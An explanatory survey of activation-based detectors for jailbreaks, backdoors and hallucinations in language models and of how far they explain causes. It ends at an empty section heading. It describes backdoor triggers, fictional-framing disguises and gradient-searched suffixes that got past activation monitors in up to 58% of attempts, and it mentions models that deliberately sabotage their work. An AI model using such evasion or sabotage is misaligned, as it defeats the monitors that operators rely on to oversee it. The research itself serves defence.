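# Tracing the causes of anomalous activations in language models, and defences that act on those causes

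## Background: activations, anomalies and causes inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. To do this, it computes a very large number of intermediate values called activations. Each activation is a number or a vector of numbers computed from a particular input, whereas the model's weights are set during training and stay the same for every input.

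Some security tools monitor a model's activations as it runs and raise an alarm when the activations depart from their usual pattern. *Exposing the Ghost in the Transformer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such tool, AbnorDetector, which picks out the layers whose activations best separate normal from abnormal cases and trains a small classifier on them. The alarm alerts an operator to something unusual, and the choice of layers gives a rough idea of where, but neither identifies the cause. Finding the cause is a job for mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a network computes its outputs. How much a defence gains from knowing the cause is an open question.

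### From tokens to an output

Most current language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments and special characters). The model first replaces each token with a vector called its embedding, which may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention sublayer followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer.

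Attention moves information between positions in the text. Each attention sublayer has several heads that run in parallel. For the current token, each head compares a "query" vector with the "key" vectors at the same position and every earlier one, and gives more weight to positions whose keys match better. The head then takes a weighted sum of the "value" vectors from those positions and passes it to the current position. This lets the position of the word "it" pick up information about the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP works on each position separately. It uses one matrix to expand the vector into a much larger set of neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each neuron (the original transformer set negative values to zero), and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original size.

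Neither sublayer overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, and this makes the architecture friendlier to analysis than it might have been. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total at each token position the residual stream and treat it as the channel through which all the layers communicate. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as

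$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k \right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $h_\ell$ is the stream after block $\ell$, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ are whatever the two sublayers of block $k$ added. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a step that for a fixed input mostly rescales the contributions.) After the last block the model multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

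Elhage and colleagues analyse a transformer with no blocks. Its embedding goes straight to the logits, so the model can predict the next token only from the current one. After "Barack", for example, it would favour "Obama". Any more complex behaviour, including every refusal and every failure to refuse, has to come from what the sublayers add to the residual stream.

Because the layers' contributions to the residual stream add up, an experimenter can remove one and see how the output changes. This additivity also makes activations hard to interpret, because whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer removes it. A strange value at block 20 may have been written at block 3.

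### Jailbreaks, backdoors and hallucinations

AbnorDetector targets three kinds of misbehaviour, and most of the research on causes concerns the same three.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would ordinarily refuse. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary refusal, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from Anthropic, declines to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia together because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. The model will write an advertisement for either one alone. A user who got the refused advertisement by putting the same request in a role-playing story would have jailbroken the model.

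A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, so a backdoored model can look normal without it. For example, a model might answer cooking questions well but reply with nonsense whenever the question contains the word "BadMagic". Zhou and colleagues used this word as a trigger in their experiments, placing it at random points in the input. Their other trigger, the phrase "Discussing OpenAI" at the start of an instruction, is harder to spot because the words are ordinary.

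A hallucination is a false or made-up statement that the model presents as fact. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", without the usual chat formatting, and the model completed it with "pickleball", although it had no information about any such person. In the chat format, the same model apologised and said it could find no record of him, as its later training had taught it to do.

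Unlike jailbreaks and triggers, hallucinations usually involve no attacker, although deceptive context can provoke them. A detector can look for a jailbreak or a trigger before the model writes anything, but nobody can check an answer for errors until the model has written it.

### Anomalous compared with what

An activation is anomalous if it differs from the activations a model produces on a reference set of normal inputs, so the same activation can be anomalous relative to one set and normal relative to another. If the set contained only English questions, a harmless question in Welsh would probably produce anomalous activations. If the set included a few triggered inputs by mistake, their activations would count as normal.

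Zhou and colleagues needed a different definition of "normal" for each threat. For jailbreaks, they used everyday instructions from Alpaca-GPT4, a public collection of questions and answers, and for backdoors, they used queries without the trigger. For hallucinations, the normal input was a question followed by its correct answer, which they compared with the same question followed by a false one. They also trained a separate classifier for each threat. A request for a pasta recipe with the trigger "BadMagic" in the middle is therefore normal for jailbreaks, but the backdoor classifier should catch it.

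In the hallucination set-up, the false answers came with the datasets, so the "abnormal" activations are those of a model reading a falsehood it did not generate. These may differ from the activations of a model that is making something up, so a cause found in this set-up may not be a cause of hallucination.

### Features and circuits

Tracing an anomaly to its cause requires dividing the model into parts that could have produced it. Single neurons mostly don't work well as these parts, because researchers keep finding polysemantic neurons, which become active for several apparently unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more properties than it has dimensions. A flat sheet of paper, for example, has room for only two perpendicular directions, but one can draw five arrows on it from a central point and still tell which are in use,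 as long as only a few are in use at once. Each of the sheet's two axes picks up a bit of nearly every arrow, as a neuron does with the model's properties. The need to share dimensions is probably considerable, since Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons in the layers below outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream by about a hundred to one. Superposition is still a hypothesis, however. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove it, and that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to represent each property separately.

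Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or learned units inside the model that each stand for one recognisable property of the input or output, such as "this text is about Texas". When a feature is a direction, projecting the activation vector onto it measures how strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition than much everyday usage, requiring a feature both to predict that the property is present and to causally affect how the model treats it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) admit in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a satisfying formal definition of a feature remains elusive, even though the field's most popular methods are meant to find features.

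A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, MLP sublayers or features, and the connections between them that together produce a given behaviour. The classic example is the induction head, which continues repeated patterns. If "Professor Okafor" has occurred once in a text, the circuit makes "Okafor" more likely after the next "Professor". One head records at each position which token came just before. A head in a later layer uses that record to find the token that followed the earlier "Professor" and copies it. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads develop only in models with at least two attention layers. Some researchers look for the circuit behind a whole class of prompts, as with induction heads, and others trace the computation on a single prompt.

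The induction head also shows why a layer may be the wrong unit for analysing a network, since it needs two layers working together. Sharkey and colleagues conclude from single-layer editing experiments that a layer is too coarse a unit for dividing up a network, and they cite evidence that some representations spread across several layers. AbnorDetector works at almost the level of whole layers, as its "critical layers" are single attention or MLP sublayers, each half a block.

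### Association and intervention

If a layer's activations look different whenever a model misbehaves, the difference is associated with the misbehaviour but may not cause it. The layer might be producing the misbehaviour, passing along the output of an earlier layer, or responding to unusual phrasing in the prompt that doesn't affect whether the model complies.

In the groundwork for AbnorDetector, Zhou and colleagues counted the active neurons in each layer of Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, on 100 normal and 100 attack queries. The count rose sharply under attack in a few layers, and they suggest that these layers are probably where the model reacts most strongly to the attack, for instance by bypassing its safety checks. That may well be true, but the counts can't establish it, because nobody changed anything in those layers to see whether the model would then refuse.

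The same limit applies to probes, small classifiers that researchers train on activations to test whether the activations contain certain information. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez and colleagues point out that when a probe detects deceptive reasoning, researchers still have to intervene on the model to learn whether the detection was a false alarm, and then do further work to explain why the model deceives.

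An intervention is a change to a component, made to measure its effect on the model's behaviour. The simplest is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. Activation patching replaces the contribution with its value from another run. In a harmless example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer or first identified the state as Texas. Using a more readable substitute for the model's MLP sublayers, they found features for Dallas, Texas, "capital" and "say a capital". In their map of influences, Dallas led to Texas, and Texas and "capital" together led to Austin.

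So far this was a hypothesis about the stand-in, so the researchers tested it on the real model. They pushed each group of features below zero, a stronger intervention than ablation. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model gave completions that weren't capitals. Finally, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found using a matching sentence about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

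That last result is hard to explain unless the Texas features contribute to the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues report that a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two-step route. An intervention gives evidence about the component that the experimenter changed, on the prompts tested, and can miss other routes to the same output.

Defenders need to know whether a layer's activity causes jailbreaks or merely accompanies them. If it merely accompanies them, it can trigger an alarm, but suppressing it might do nothing or might damage ordinary answers. An attacker who jailbroke the model without affecting that layer would also evade the alarm. A component that causes the model to comply with a harmful request is more promising to guard, provided that it is the only one that does so.

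### The question AbnorDetector leaves open

Zhou and colleagues' detector isolates anomalous activations by layer, but they acknowledge that it "currently lacks microscopic causal interpretations of these patterns". They think that knowing the layer already helps in designing targeted countermeasures, and that an attacker trying to imitate normal activations while still extracting harmful output would face a much harder problem. But they expect an arms race, so they call for future work that uses mechanistic interpretability to find the underlying causes and builds "fully causality-aware defenses" on them. They don't say what such a defence would look like, or how anyone would check that it was based on an actual cause.

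There are three positions on how much a defender must know about an anomaly. The least demanding is that detection is enough, because an operator with an accurate, fast and hard-to-evade alarm can block the output without knowing what produced it. The second is that the defender should establish whether the model reached its output by an unusual mechanism, and can flag the case without explaining the mechanism. The third, which is behind the call for causality-aware defences, is that the defender must trace the anomaly to the components that produce the unwanted behaviour and show by intervention that those components cause it.

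## The case for layer-level detection

According to the first of the three positions, an accurate alarm is enough for a company that runs a language model to decide whether to let it answer a prompt. The company has to decide when the prompt arrives and can't wait for researchers to trace the cause. Similarly, a bank will freeze a card that pays for petrol in Leeds and a hotel in Manila within the same hour, without knowing who copied it or how.

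The comparison holds only if the alarm catches most attacks, rarely goes off for ordinary users, takes little compute to run, and works against more than one kind of threat. It also has to keep working against attackers who know about it. Zhou and colleagues claim that AbnorDetector meets most of these requirements.

### How AbnorDetector works

In a paper first posted in April 2025, Zhou and colleagues describe an approach they call hidden state forensics. Hidden states are the activations that each layer passes on. In the last block of Llama-2-7b-chat, they found that the average correlation-based distance between a normal prompt and an attack prompt was 0.333, twice the 0.167 between two normal prompts.

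The first step is to find the sublayers where the difference is largest. This takes a set of normal inputs and a set of abnormal ones. For each sublayer, AbnorDetector averages the activations over each set:

$$\mathbf{F}_i = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \phi\left(H_i(x)\right)$$

Here $D$ is one of the two sets, $|D|$ is the number of inputs in it, and $H_i(x)$ is the activation vector at the attention or MLP sublayer of block $i$ for the input $x$. In the Full version of the detector, the function $\phi$ leaves the vector unchanged. In the Lite version, it replaces each entry with 1 if the entry exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and with 0 otherwise.

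The detector then compares the normal average with the abnormal one by their cosine similarity:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbf{F}_i^{N} \cdot \mathbf{F}_i^{Abn}}{\lVert \mathbf{F}_i^{N} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{F}_i^{Abn} \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity is 1 if the two averages point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, so a low value marks a sublayer that responds differently to abnormal inputs. AbnorDetector ranks the attention and MLP sublayers separately, starting with the least similar, and keeps the top fraction $\alpha$ of the attention sublayers and $\beta$ of the MLP sublayers as its critical layers. One weakness of this ranking is that cosine similarity ignores length, so a sublayer whose activations all doubled during an attack would score 1 and rank last.

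Suppose a model has four blocks and each activation vector has two entries. At the MLP of block 1, the average vectors are (0.3, 0.4) for normal prompts and (0.4, 0.3) for attacks. Their dot product is 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.24 and both have length 0.5, so their similarity is 0.24 / 0.25 = 0.96. At the MLP of block 2, the averages are (0.4, 0.3) and (0, 0.5), so the similarity is 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.60. If the similarities at the MLPs of blocks 3 and 4 are 0.99 and 0.80, $\beta$ = 0.5 keeps the two MLPs with the lowest similarities, those of blocks 2 and 4.

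The second step turns each new input into numbers for a classifier. Both versions use the activations at the last token of the input, since attention can bring information from the whole prompt to that position. Full passes on the complete activation vectors of all the critical layers. Lite passes on a single number for each critical layer, which is the count of entries above the threshold:

$$N_i(x) = \sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\left[a_{i,j}(x) > \theta\right]$$

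where $a_{i,j}(x)$ is entry $j$ of the vector. Zhou and colleagues set $\theta$ between 0.05 and 0.2, depending on the model. If a prompt in the toy model produces (0.1, 0.6) at the MLP of block 2 and (0.3, 0.3) at that of block 4, Full passes on those four numbers. With $\theta$ = 0.2, Lite passes on the counts 1 and 2.

The gap between the versions is much wider in a real model. Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 entries. Lite reduces a prompt to 32 counts when it keeps half of the sublayers, while Full uses 65,536 values when it keeps a quarter.

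The last step is the classifier, a small five-layer neural network. Zhou and colleagues train a separate one for each threat on labelled examples, so the method needs examples of each threat in advance. They suggest that a detector trained only on normal inputs could use the same features and might catch previously unseen attacks, but they didn't build one.

### How well it detects

The tests covered four open models: Llama-2-7b-chat, the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct, and Google's Gemma-7b-it ("B" means billion parameters). For jailbreaks, Zhou and colleagues trained the classifier on 400 everyday prompts and 400 attacks of four kinds, ranging from persuasive templates to suffixes found by an optimisation program. They tested it on 100 new everyday prompts and 100 new attacks of each kind. For hallucinations, they trained on 1,600 questions and tested on 400, each with a correct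 and a false answer. For backdoors, they trained on 800 prompts with a trigger and 800 without, and tested on 200 of each.

| Threat | Lite, keeping half of the sublayers | Full, keeping a quarter of the sublayers |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 97.43% | about 99.5% |
| Hallucinations | 82.69% | 88.17% to 91.88%, depending on the model |
| Backdoors | 91.96% | about 99.8% |

Zhou and colleagues give the averages in the Lite column as their headline results, without naming the version. The jailbreak and backdoor figures match the averages of Lite's scores across the models. The hallucination figure is presumably Lite's as well, since Full scored at least 88.17% on every model. The headline figures therefore understate the method's best performance.

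It also did better than the tools Zhou and colleagues compared it with. GradSafe, a jailbreak detector that examines gradients instead of activations, averaged 65.8% on the same five sources and missed every attack of one kind. ONION, which deletes suspicious words from a prompt to disable a possible trigger, succeeded 87% of the time at its most aggressive setting, but that setting removed 22% of the words on average.

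The hallucination results vary much more than the others. Three of the four question sets come with background text, which a false answer tends to contradict. The fourth, TruthfulQA, tests factual accuracy without background text. On it, Full averaged 67.96% and Lite did only slightly better than guessing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the contradictions make the other sets easier. If so, the classifier may mostly be detecting contradictions between two pieces of text, and 68% is a better guide to how it would do on a question with no background text.

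A simpler signal may also work just as well. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of activation probes for hallucination, reports that the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probes did in every model above 410 million parameters. The study still supports a narrower use for probes, in settings such as medical or legal advice where an operator wants a warning before the model writes anything.

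For jailbreaks, the most informative test uses attacks from collections that were not used in training. Full scored between 91% and 100% on these, depending on the model and the collection. Lite scored between 71% and 100%, with its lowest score on the 70B model, where Full scored 100% on the same collection. These results are fairly good evidence that the classifier learned more than the wording of particular attack templates, but they can't show that it responds to malicious content itself. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that an activation monitor's scores can separate two test sets almost perfectly without the monitor identifying malicious content.

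Full wrongly flagged at most 1.67% of the everyday prompts, and Lite at most 4.33%. Even these rates can overwhelm an operator with false alarms if attacks are rare.

AbnorDetector also adds little processing time. It reuses activations that the model computes anyway, so most of the extra time goes to copying them out of the processor's memory. Llama-2-7b-chat took 52.86 seconds to process 1,000 inputs of 256 tokens, and Lite added about six seconds, or 11.63%, when it kept half of the sublayers. Keeping a quarter of them halved the extra time. For the 70B model, Lite added between 1.26% and 1.56%.

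### What an attacker would have to imitate

An attacker who knows about the detector will look for prompts that produce normal activations. Zhou and colleagues expect this to be hard, since the prompt must also get a harmful answer. That is plausible, but they didn't run such an attack.

Sentinel, a similar detector that combines signals from several depths of the model, provides a partial test. Liu, He and colleagues describe it in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They first trained a separate probe at every layer, using 1,000 harmful prompts derived from explicit images and 1,000 harmless descriptions of home life. On Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, the probe at the embedding barely distinguished the two sets, but probes from the first block onwards separated them well.

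They then disguised the harmful prompts in various ways, such as by opening with a statement that what followed was fictional. On Qwen3-4B, early-layer probes still flagged most of these prompts, but final-layer probes missed them. On other models, adding the disclaimer at the end mainly disrupted the middle layers. No layer was reliable against every disguise, but different layers tended to fail on different disguises.

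Sentinel exploits this by first discarding layers whose probes separate the two sets poorly. From the rest, it picks a few (five to eight in the six models with published results) whose probes respond differently from one another to the various disguises. It joins their activations into one vector, and a small classifier makes the decision. AbnorDetector instead keeps whichever layers differ most, even if several carry the same information.

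Liu and colleagues interpret their results as a gap between recognition and enforcement: the model registers that a prompt is harmful, but later layers override the signal. In one comparison, disguising prompts reduced refusals by 41% but mid-layer probe performance by only 6%. They explicitly don't claim that the model uses the features their probes find, and they ran no intervention that would show an override. This hardly matters if the goal is only to raise an alarm, because a monitor can act on information in the activations even when the model doesn't.

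To test evasion, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows everything about the detector and uses gradients to search for a suffix that brings a harmful prompt's score below the alarm threshold. Against a detector that used a single layer, the attack worked every time, in about 13 steps on average. Against one that used several layers, the success rate rose from 17% to 58% and then levelled off. Changes that lowered the score in an early layer often raised it in a deeper one, so the attacker couldn't easily lower the score in every layer at once.

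These results give Zhou and colleagues' argument some support, but they don't show that evasion is impractical. A 58% success rate is high, and it is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' claim that Sentinel stays above 94% accuracy under attacks of this kind. But the search was optimised only for getting past the detector, so an attacker who also needed a harmful answer might do worse. In a further test, the attack also had to keep the activations close to those of the original, refused prompt, and it failed. A real attacker would have to meet this condition only if the defender monitored for it.

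Sentinel's ordinary accuracy averaged between 90.5% and 93.7% across four test collections, depending on the model, compared with 58.3% for Llama-Guard-3-8B, a separate model from Meta that screens text. Sentinel scored about 84% on one of the four, a mix of harmful and harmless prompts from tweets and other sources. But about 84% of those prompts are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would score the same. Judging by the published precision and recall, Sentinel came close to doing this, flagging more than nine in ten of the harmless prompts. With the threshold set to allow one false alarm per thousand harmless prompts, it caught between 1% and 14% of the harmful ones.

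The training data is a likely reason, since nearly anything on the internet looks unlike a warm description of family life. Sentinel did much better on a mixture of harmful and harmless multi-turn conversations, reaching 97% accuracy without further training.

### Activation probes in production

The best evidence for layer-level detection comes from companies that monitor their own models. In January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published a paper on activation probes for live services. Both companies' probes learn from labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, so they are not strictly anomaly detectors, but AbnorDetector's classifiers learn the same way.

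Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system, which aims to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that scores every exchange while the model is writing its reply. At each token $t$ the probe computes

$$p_t = \sigma\left(W^\top \psi_t + b\right)$$

where $\psi_t$ is a single long vector made of the activations from all the layers, $W$ and $b$ are values fixed in training, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. A running average smooths the scores before they reach the threshold, so that one odd token doesn't set off the alarm. If the smoothed score is too high, the exchange goes to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for the purpose. The final score gives 55% of the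 weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier.

Anthropic ran the system alongside live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. It used 3.5% as much computing power as the company's previous safeguards. Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it, making about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, but no attack worked on all eight.

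A probe needs little compute because it reuses the model's own activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. The probe also made different mistakes from the text classifiers, so combining it with one of them worked better than combining two text classifiers. The activations therefore seem to carry useful information that a second model given the same text tends to miss.

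Google DeepMind's probes are designed to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that their findings informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Their main difficulty was with long prompts. A simple probe averages its score over all the tokens, so a harmful request buried in a lot of harmless code barely changes the result. One such probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts. The researchers' preferred design averages scores over sliding windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. It missed 3%, even though they had trained it only on short prompts.

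This probe made errors about as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model prompted to do the same job, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Using the two together gave the best results, although the margins of error were wide. The probe classified the clear cases, and the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, went to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Disguised attacks remained a serious problem. When another model rewrote harmful requests as innocent-looking stories, the probe missed 42% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed gradually over a conversation. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do little to reduce the success of determined, adaptive attacks.

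Neither paper explains what causes harmful text to produce the activations its probes detect, and neither company required such an explanation before going ahead. They relied on trials and on people trying to break their systems. This is strong evidence that detection without explanation is useful, but it isn't evidence that a probe is enough by itself, because in both systems a second model checks the doubtful cases.

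*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) describes activation monitors as an increasingly common part of the safeguards on deployed models. It also raises the problem that companies keep updating their models while monitors trained on the old activations stay the same. Smaller changes seem less worrying. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that the slight numerical differences from running a model at another precision, or handling more requests at once, did not harm probes that read the prompt.

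The method may also extend to threats that AbnorDetector doesn't cover. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of models that deliberately sabotage their work, reports that probes outperformed every text monitor that could see only the model's actions, and cost far less to run. It also warns that false alarms may be a problem in real use, and that a probe can only be as accurate as the model's own beliefs.

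### What the layer adds

Zhou and colleagues also claim that knowing the layer already helps with mitigation, but there is much less evidence for this. The clearest benefit is a shorter running time, since monitoring fewer sublayers means copying fewer activations. The other proposals are untested. Liu and colleagues suggest stopping the model as soon as a middle layer gives a strong signal, before it produces any text, or training larger models to behave safely at intermediate depths as well as in their final output. Either might work, and an engineer would need at least a rough idea of the depth to try it.

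The production systems, however, don't depend on finding critical layers. Google DeepMind's probes read one layer from the middle of the model. Anthropic's probes read every layer, and when Cunningham and colleagues used fewer, the probe consistently did worse. With every layer, about 1.4% of the attacks in their test set succeeded.

Detecting a problem in the activations also doesn't mean that changing them will fix it. *Detection Without Correction* used its probes' findings to try to correct hallucinations by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations as it runs. This failed in all seven models tested.

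## What an anomalous layer does not explain

A layer's activity can reliably indicate a problem even when that layer is the wrong place to fix it. Zhou and colleagues chose AbnorDetector's critical layers by differences in activity, without intervening on them. A critical layer may therefore be where the misbehaviour starts, but it may also just pass on what an earlier layer wrote, or change during an attack without affecting the output.

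### Origin, relay and bystander

A hypothetical model has three components, A, B and C, each of which writes a single number. On a clean prompt, all three write 0. On an attack, A writes 1. B and C both read A's number, and B writes five times that number while C writes eight times it. The output depends only on B, and the model misbehaves if B's number is above 0.

Activation patching, with the restored values taken from the clean prompt, gives these results:

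| Run | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 | normal |
| Attack | 1 | 5 | 8 | misbehaviour |
| Attack, with A restored | 0 | 0 | 0 | normal |
| Attack, with B restored | 1 | 0 | 8 | normal |
| Attack, with C restored | 1 | 5 | 0 | misbehaviour |

C shows the largest difference, followed by B and then A. A detector that kept only the top component would therefore monitor C, but restoring C has no effect on the output, while restoring either A or B repairs it. Patching also identifies A as the origin and B as the relay, because restoring A returns B to 0, but restoring B leaves A at 1.

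The toy example ranks components by size and AbnorDetector uses cosine similarity, but the problem remains with either measure. Suppose each component also writes a constant 10, so that its clean vector is (10, 0) and the attack vectors are (10, 1) for A, (10, 5) for B and (10, 8) for C. The cosine similarities between the clean and attack vectors are about 0.995 for A, 0.894 for B and 0.781 for C. C has the lowest similarity, so it is still the most "critical".

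In a real model, a change in one early sublayer can reach nearly everything after it through the residual stream, so many sublayers may look anomalous only because they pass the change on or are affected by it. One of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons is consistent with this. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the Lite version of their detector identified jailbreaks with 96.33% accuracy when it used only attention sublayers and 99.07% when it used only MLP sublayers. For backdoors, the figures were 99.75% and 98.50%. Since either set of sublayers is enough for detection, it is hard to believe that the ranking has isolated the source of the misbehaviour. The same results would also fit a model in which many sublayers contribute to the misbehaviour, and only an intervention could distinguish between these explanations.

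A sublayer also writes thousands of numbers, only some of which may affect the model's output. A large activation is not suspicious in itself, since language models produce a few extreme ones on ordinary text.

### What else differs between the prompts

Patching could show where the difference in activations begins, but that difference might have little to do with misbehaviour. In the jailbreak tests, all the normal prompts came from Alpaca-GPT4 and all the attacks from other sources. The two groups therefore differ in topic, template and vocabulary as well as in whether they are attacks, and a classifier could use any of these differences to separate them.

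In LAA, one of the attack sets, each request sits inside a long fixed template. The Full version of AbnorDetector caught every LAA prompt on all four models, and Zhou and colleagues attribute the high scores on this set to the template. A plain text search for the template would presumably catch them all too.

The backdoor tests have a similar weakness, because the abnormal prompts contain a trigger and the normal ones don't. The classifier may be detecting the effect of the backdoor, or just the word "BadMagic". Running the same prompts through a copy of the model without the backdoor would help show which, but Zhou and colleagues don't report doing so.

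In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers of this general kind learn to recognise harmful content. They trained simple classifiers on the final layer's activations at the last token, using harmless prompts from one collection and harmful requests from another. On new prompts from the same two collections, accuracy was above 98%. They then tested the classifiers on harmful requests from two unseen collections. On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one classifier with 99.4% accuracy on the familiar collections caught fewer than 1% of these requests. None of the 14 classifiers in this test caught more than 44% of either unseen collection.

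Wang and colleagues also trained a naive Bayes classifier, an old statistical method, on counts of words and short phrases, without using the model's activations. It scored between 84% and 100% on the familiar collections, and mostly above 95%, so telling them apart evidently takes very little understanding of harm. This suggests that the other classifiers had also learned to recognise wording.

GPT-4o then replaced the harmful part of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased them without changing their meaning, the classifiers correctly classified between 83% and 100% as harmless. Single words also affected the classifiers, which wrongly flagged between 40% and 80% of a set of innocent questions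 with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

These experiments make a strong case against classifiers trained on one harmless and one harmful collection. They are less conclusive about AbnorDetector, which was trained on four kinds of attack, uses activations from many layers and did well on two new attack collections. But AbnorDetector's normal prompts all came from a single collection, and its test on new attacks included no new harmless collection. The experiments also tested only what these classifiers learned, so a classifier trained on better-matched prompts might still find information about harm in the same activations.

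Better-matched prompts would vary the content of the request and its form separately. AbnorDetector's jailbreak data covers only two of the four combinations:

| | Plain wording | Attack template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | everyday prompts from Alpaca-GPT4 | missing |
| Harmful request | missing | the four sets of attacks |

A safety-trained model usually refuses harmful requests in plain wording. If the detector flags a refused request, it is responding to the subject, since the model's safeguards did not fail. If it flags a harmless request placed in a jailbreak template, such as a request for a pancake recipe, it is responding to the template. The evidence that it detects jailbreaking would be much stronger if it flagged neither kind of prompt but still caught working jailbreaks.

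Failed attacks would be another useful control. Zhou and colleagues say their attack prompts trigger abnormal behaviour, but they do not report checking whether the model complied with each one. If some attacks failed, the classifier learned to label those refusals abnormal too.

The same ambiguity affects claims about when a model recognises an attack. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) reports that jailbreak and harmless prompts become reliably separable in early layers, and takes this to mean that the model encodes adversarial intent soon after the embedding. That may be right, but the separation could also come from wording and layout, which are often unusual in jailbreak prompts and which one would expect a model to register in early layers.

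### How the reference set changes the alarm

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of reference prompts matters. They tested four detectors that use a model's activations or gradients on four models and twelve families of jailbreak.

One of the detectors, MTK, has a bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer, it sorts them by their distance from the new prompt and calculates the average rank of the $k$ nearest harmless ones:

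$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the number of harmful reference prompts that are closer than the $j$-th nearest harmless one. If $k$ is 3 and the order is harmless, harmful, harmless, harmful, harmful, harmless, the values of $m_j$ are 0, 1 and 3, and $r$ is 2 + 4/3, or about 3.33. If someone replaces the last two harmful prompts with others that are further away than the third harmless one, the values become 0, 1 and 1, and $r$ falls to about 2.67. A standard anomaly-detection program then tests whether the ranks across the layers are unusual.

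Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the harmful reference prompts with examples of one kind of attack and kept the rest of the set-up fixed. Changes like this could substantially alter which families of jailbreak the detector caught, and improving coverage of one family could reduce coverage of others. These experiments show what causes the detector's score to change, but not why the model complies with a jailbreak.

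The harmless prompts matter just as much, because engineers use them to set the alarm threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds to allow 5% false alarms on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied them to real users' prompts from ToxicChat. MTK's false alarm rate rose to between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model, and a simple linear probe's rate reached 19.8% on Llama-2. AbnorDetector's low false alarm rates were all measured on Alpaca-GPT4, so they may be a poor guide to how often it would interrupt real users.

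### No common signature of abnormality

Zhou and colleagues say that different threats may need separate classifiers because their features have different distributions, so one classifier might not handle jailbreaks, backdoors and hallucinations together. The three detectors share a procedure for finding differences, which would work on almost any two groups of prompts that a model processes differently. Their results therefore do not show that misbehaviour in general leaves a recognisable mark, although the term "anomalous activation" can suggest this.

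The results on TruthfulQA, the question set without background text, support the same conclusion. On Llama-2-7b-chat, Lite scored between 47% and 55% with every selection of sublayers that Zhou and colleagues tried, where guessing would score 50%. Counting active neurons therefore does not reliably detect false answers to these questions. Full does better, so the complete activations do contain some information about whether an answer is false.

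Zhou and colleagues don't report training one classifier on all three threats or testing the jailbreak classifier on backdoors, so the threats could still share a signal that nobody has looked for.

### Intervening on layers

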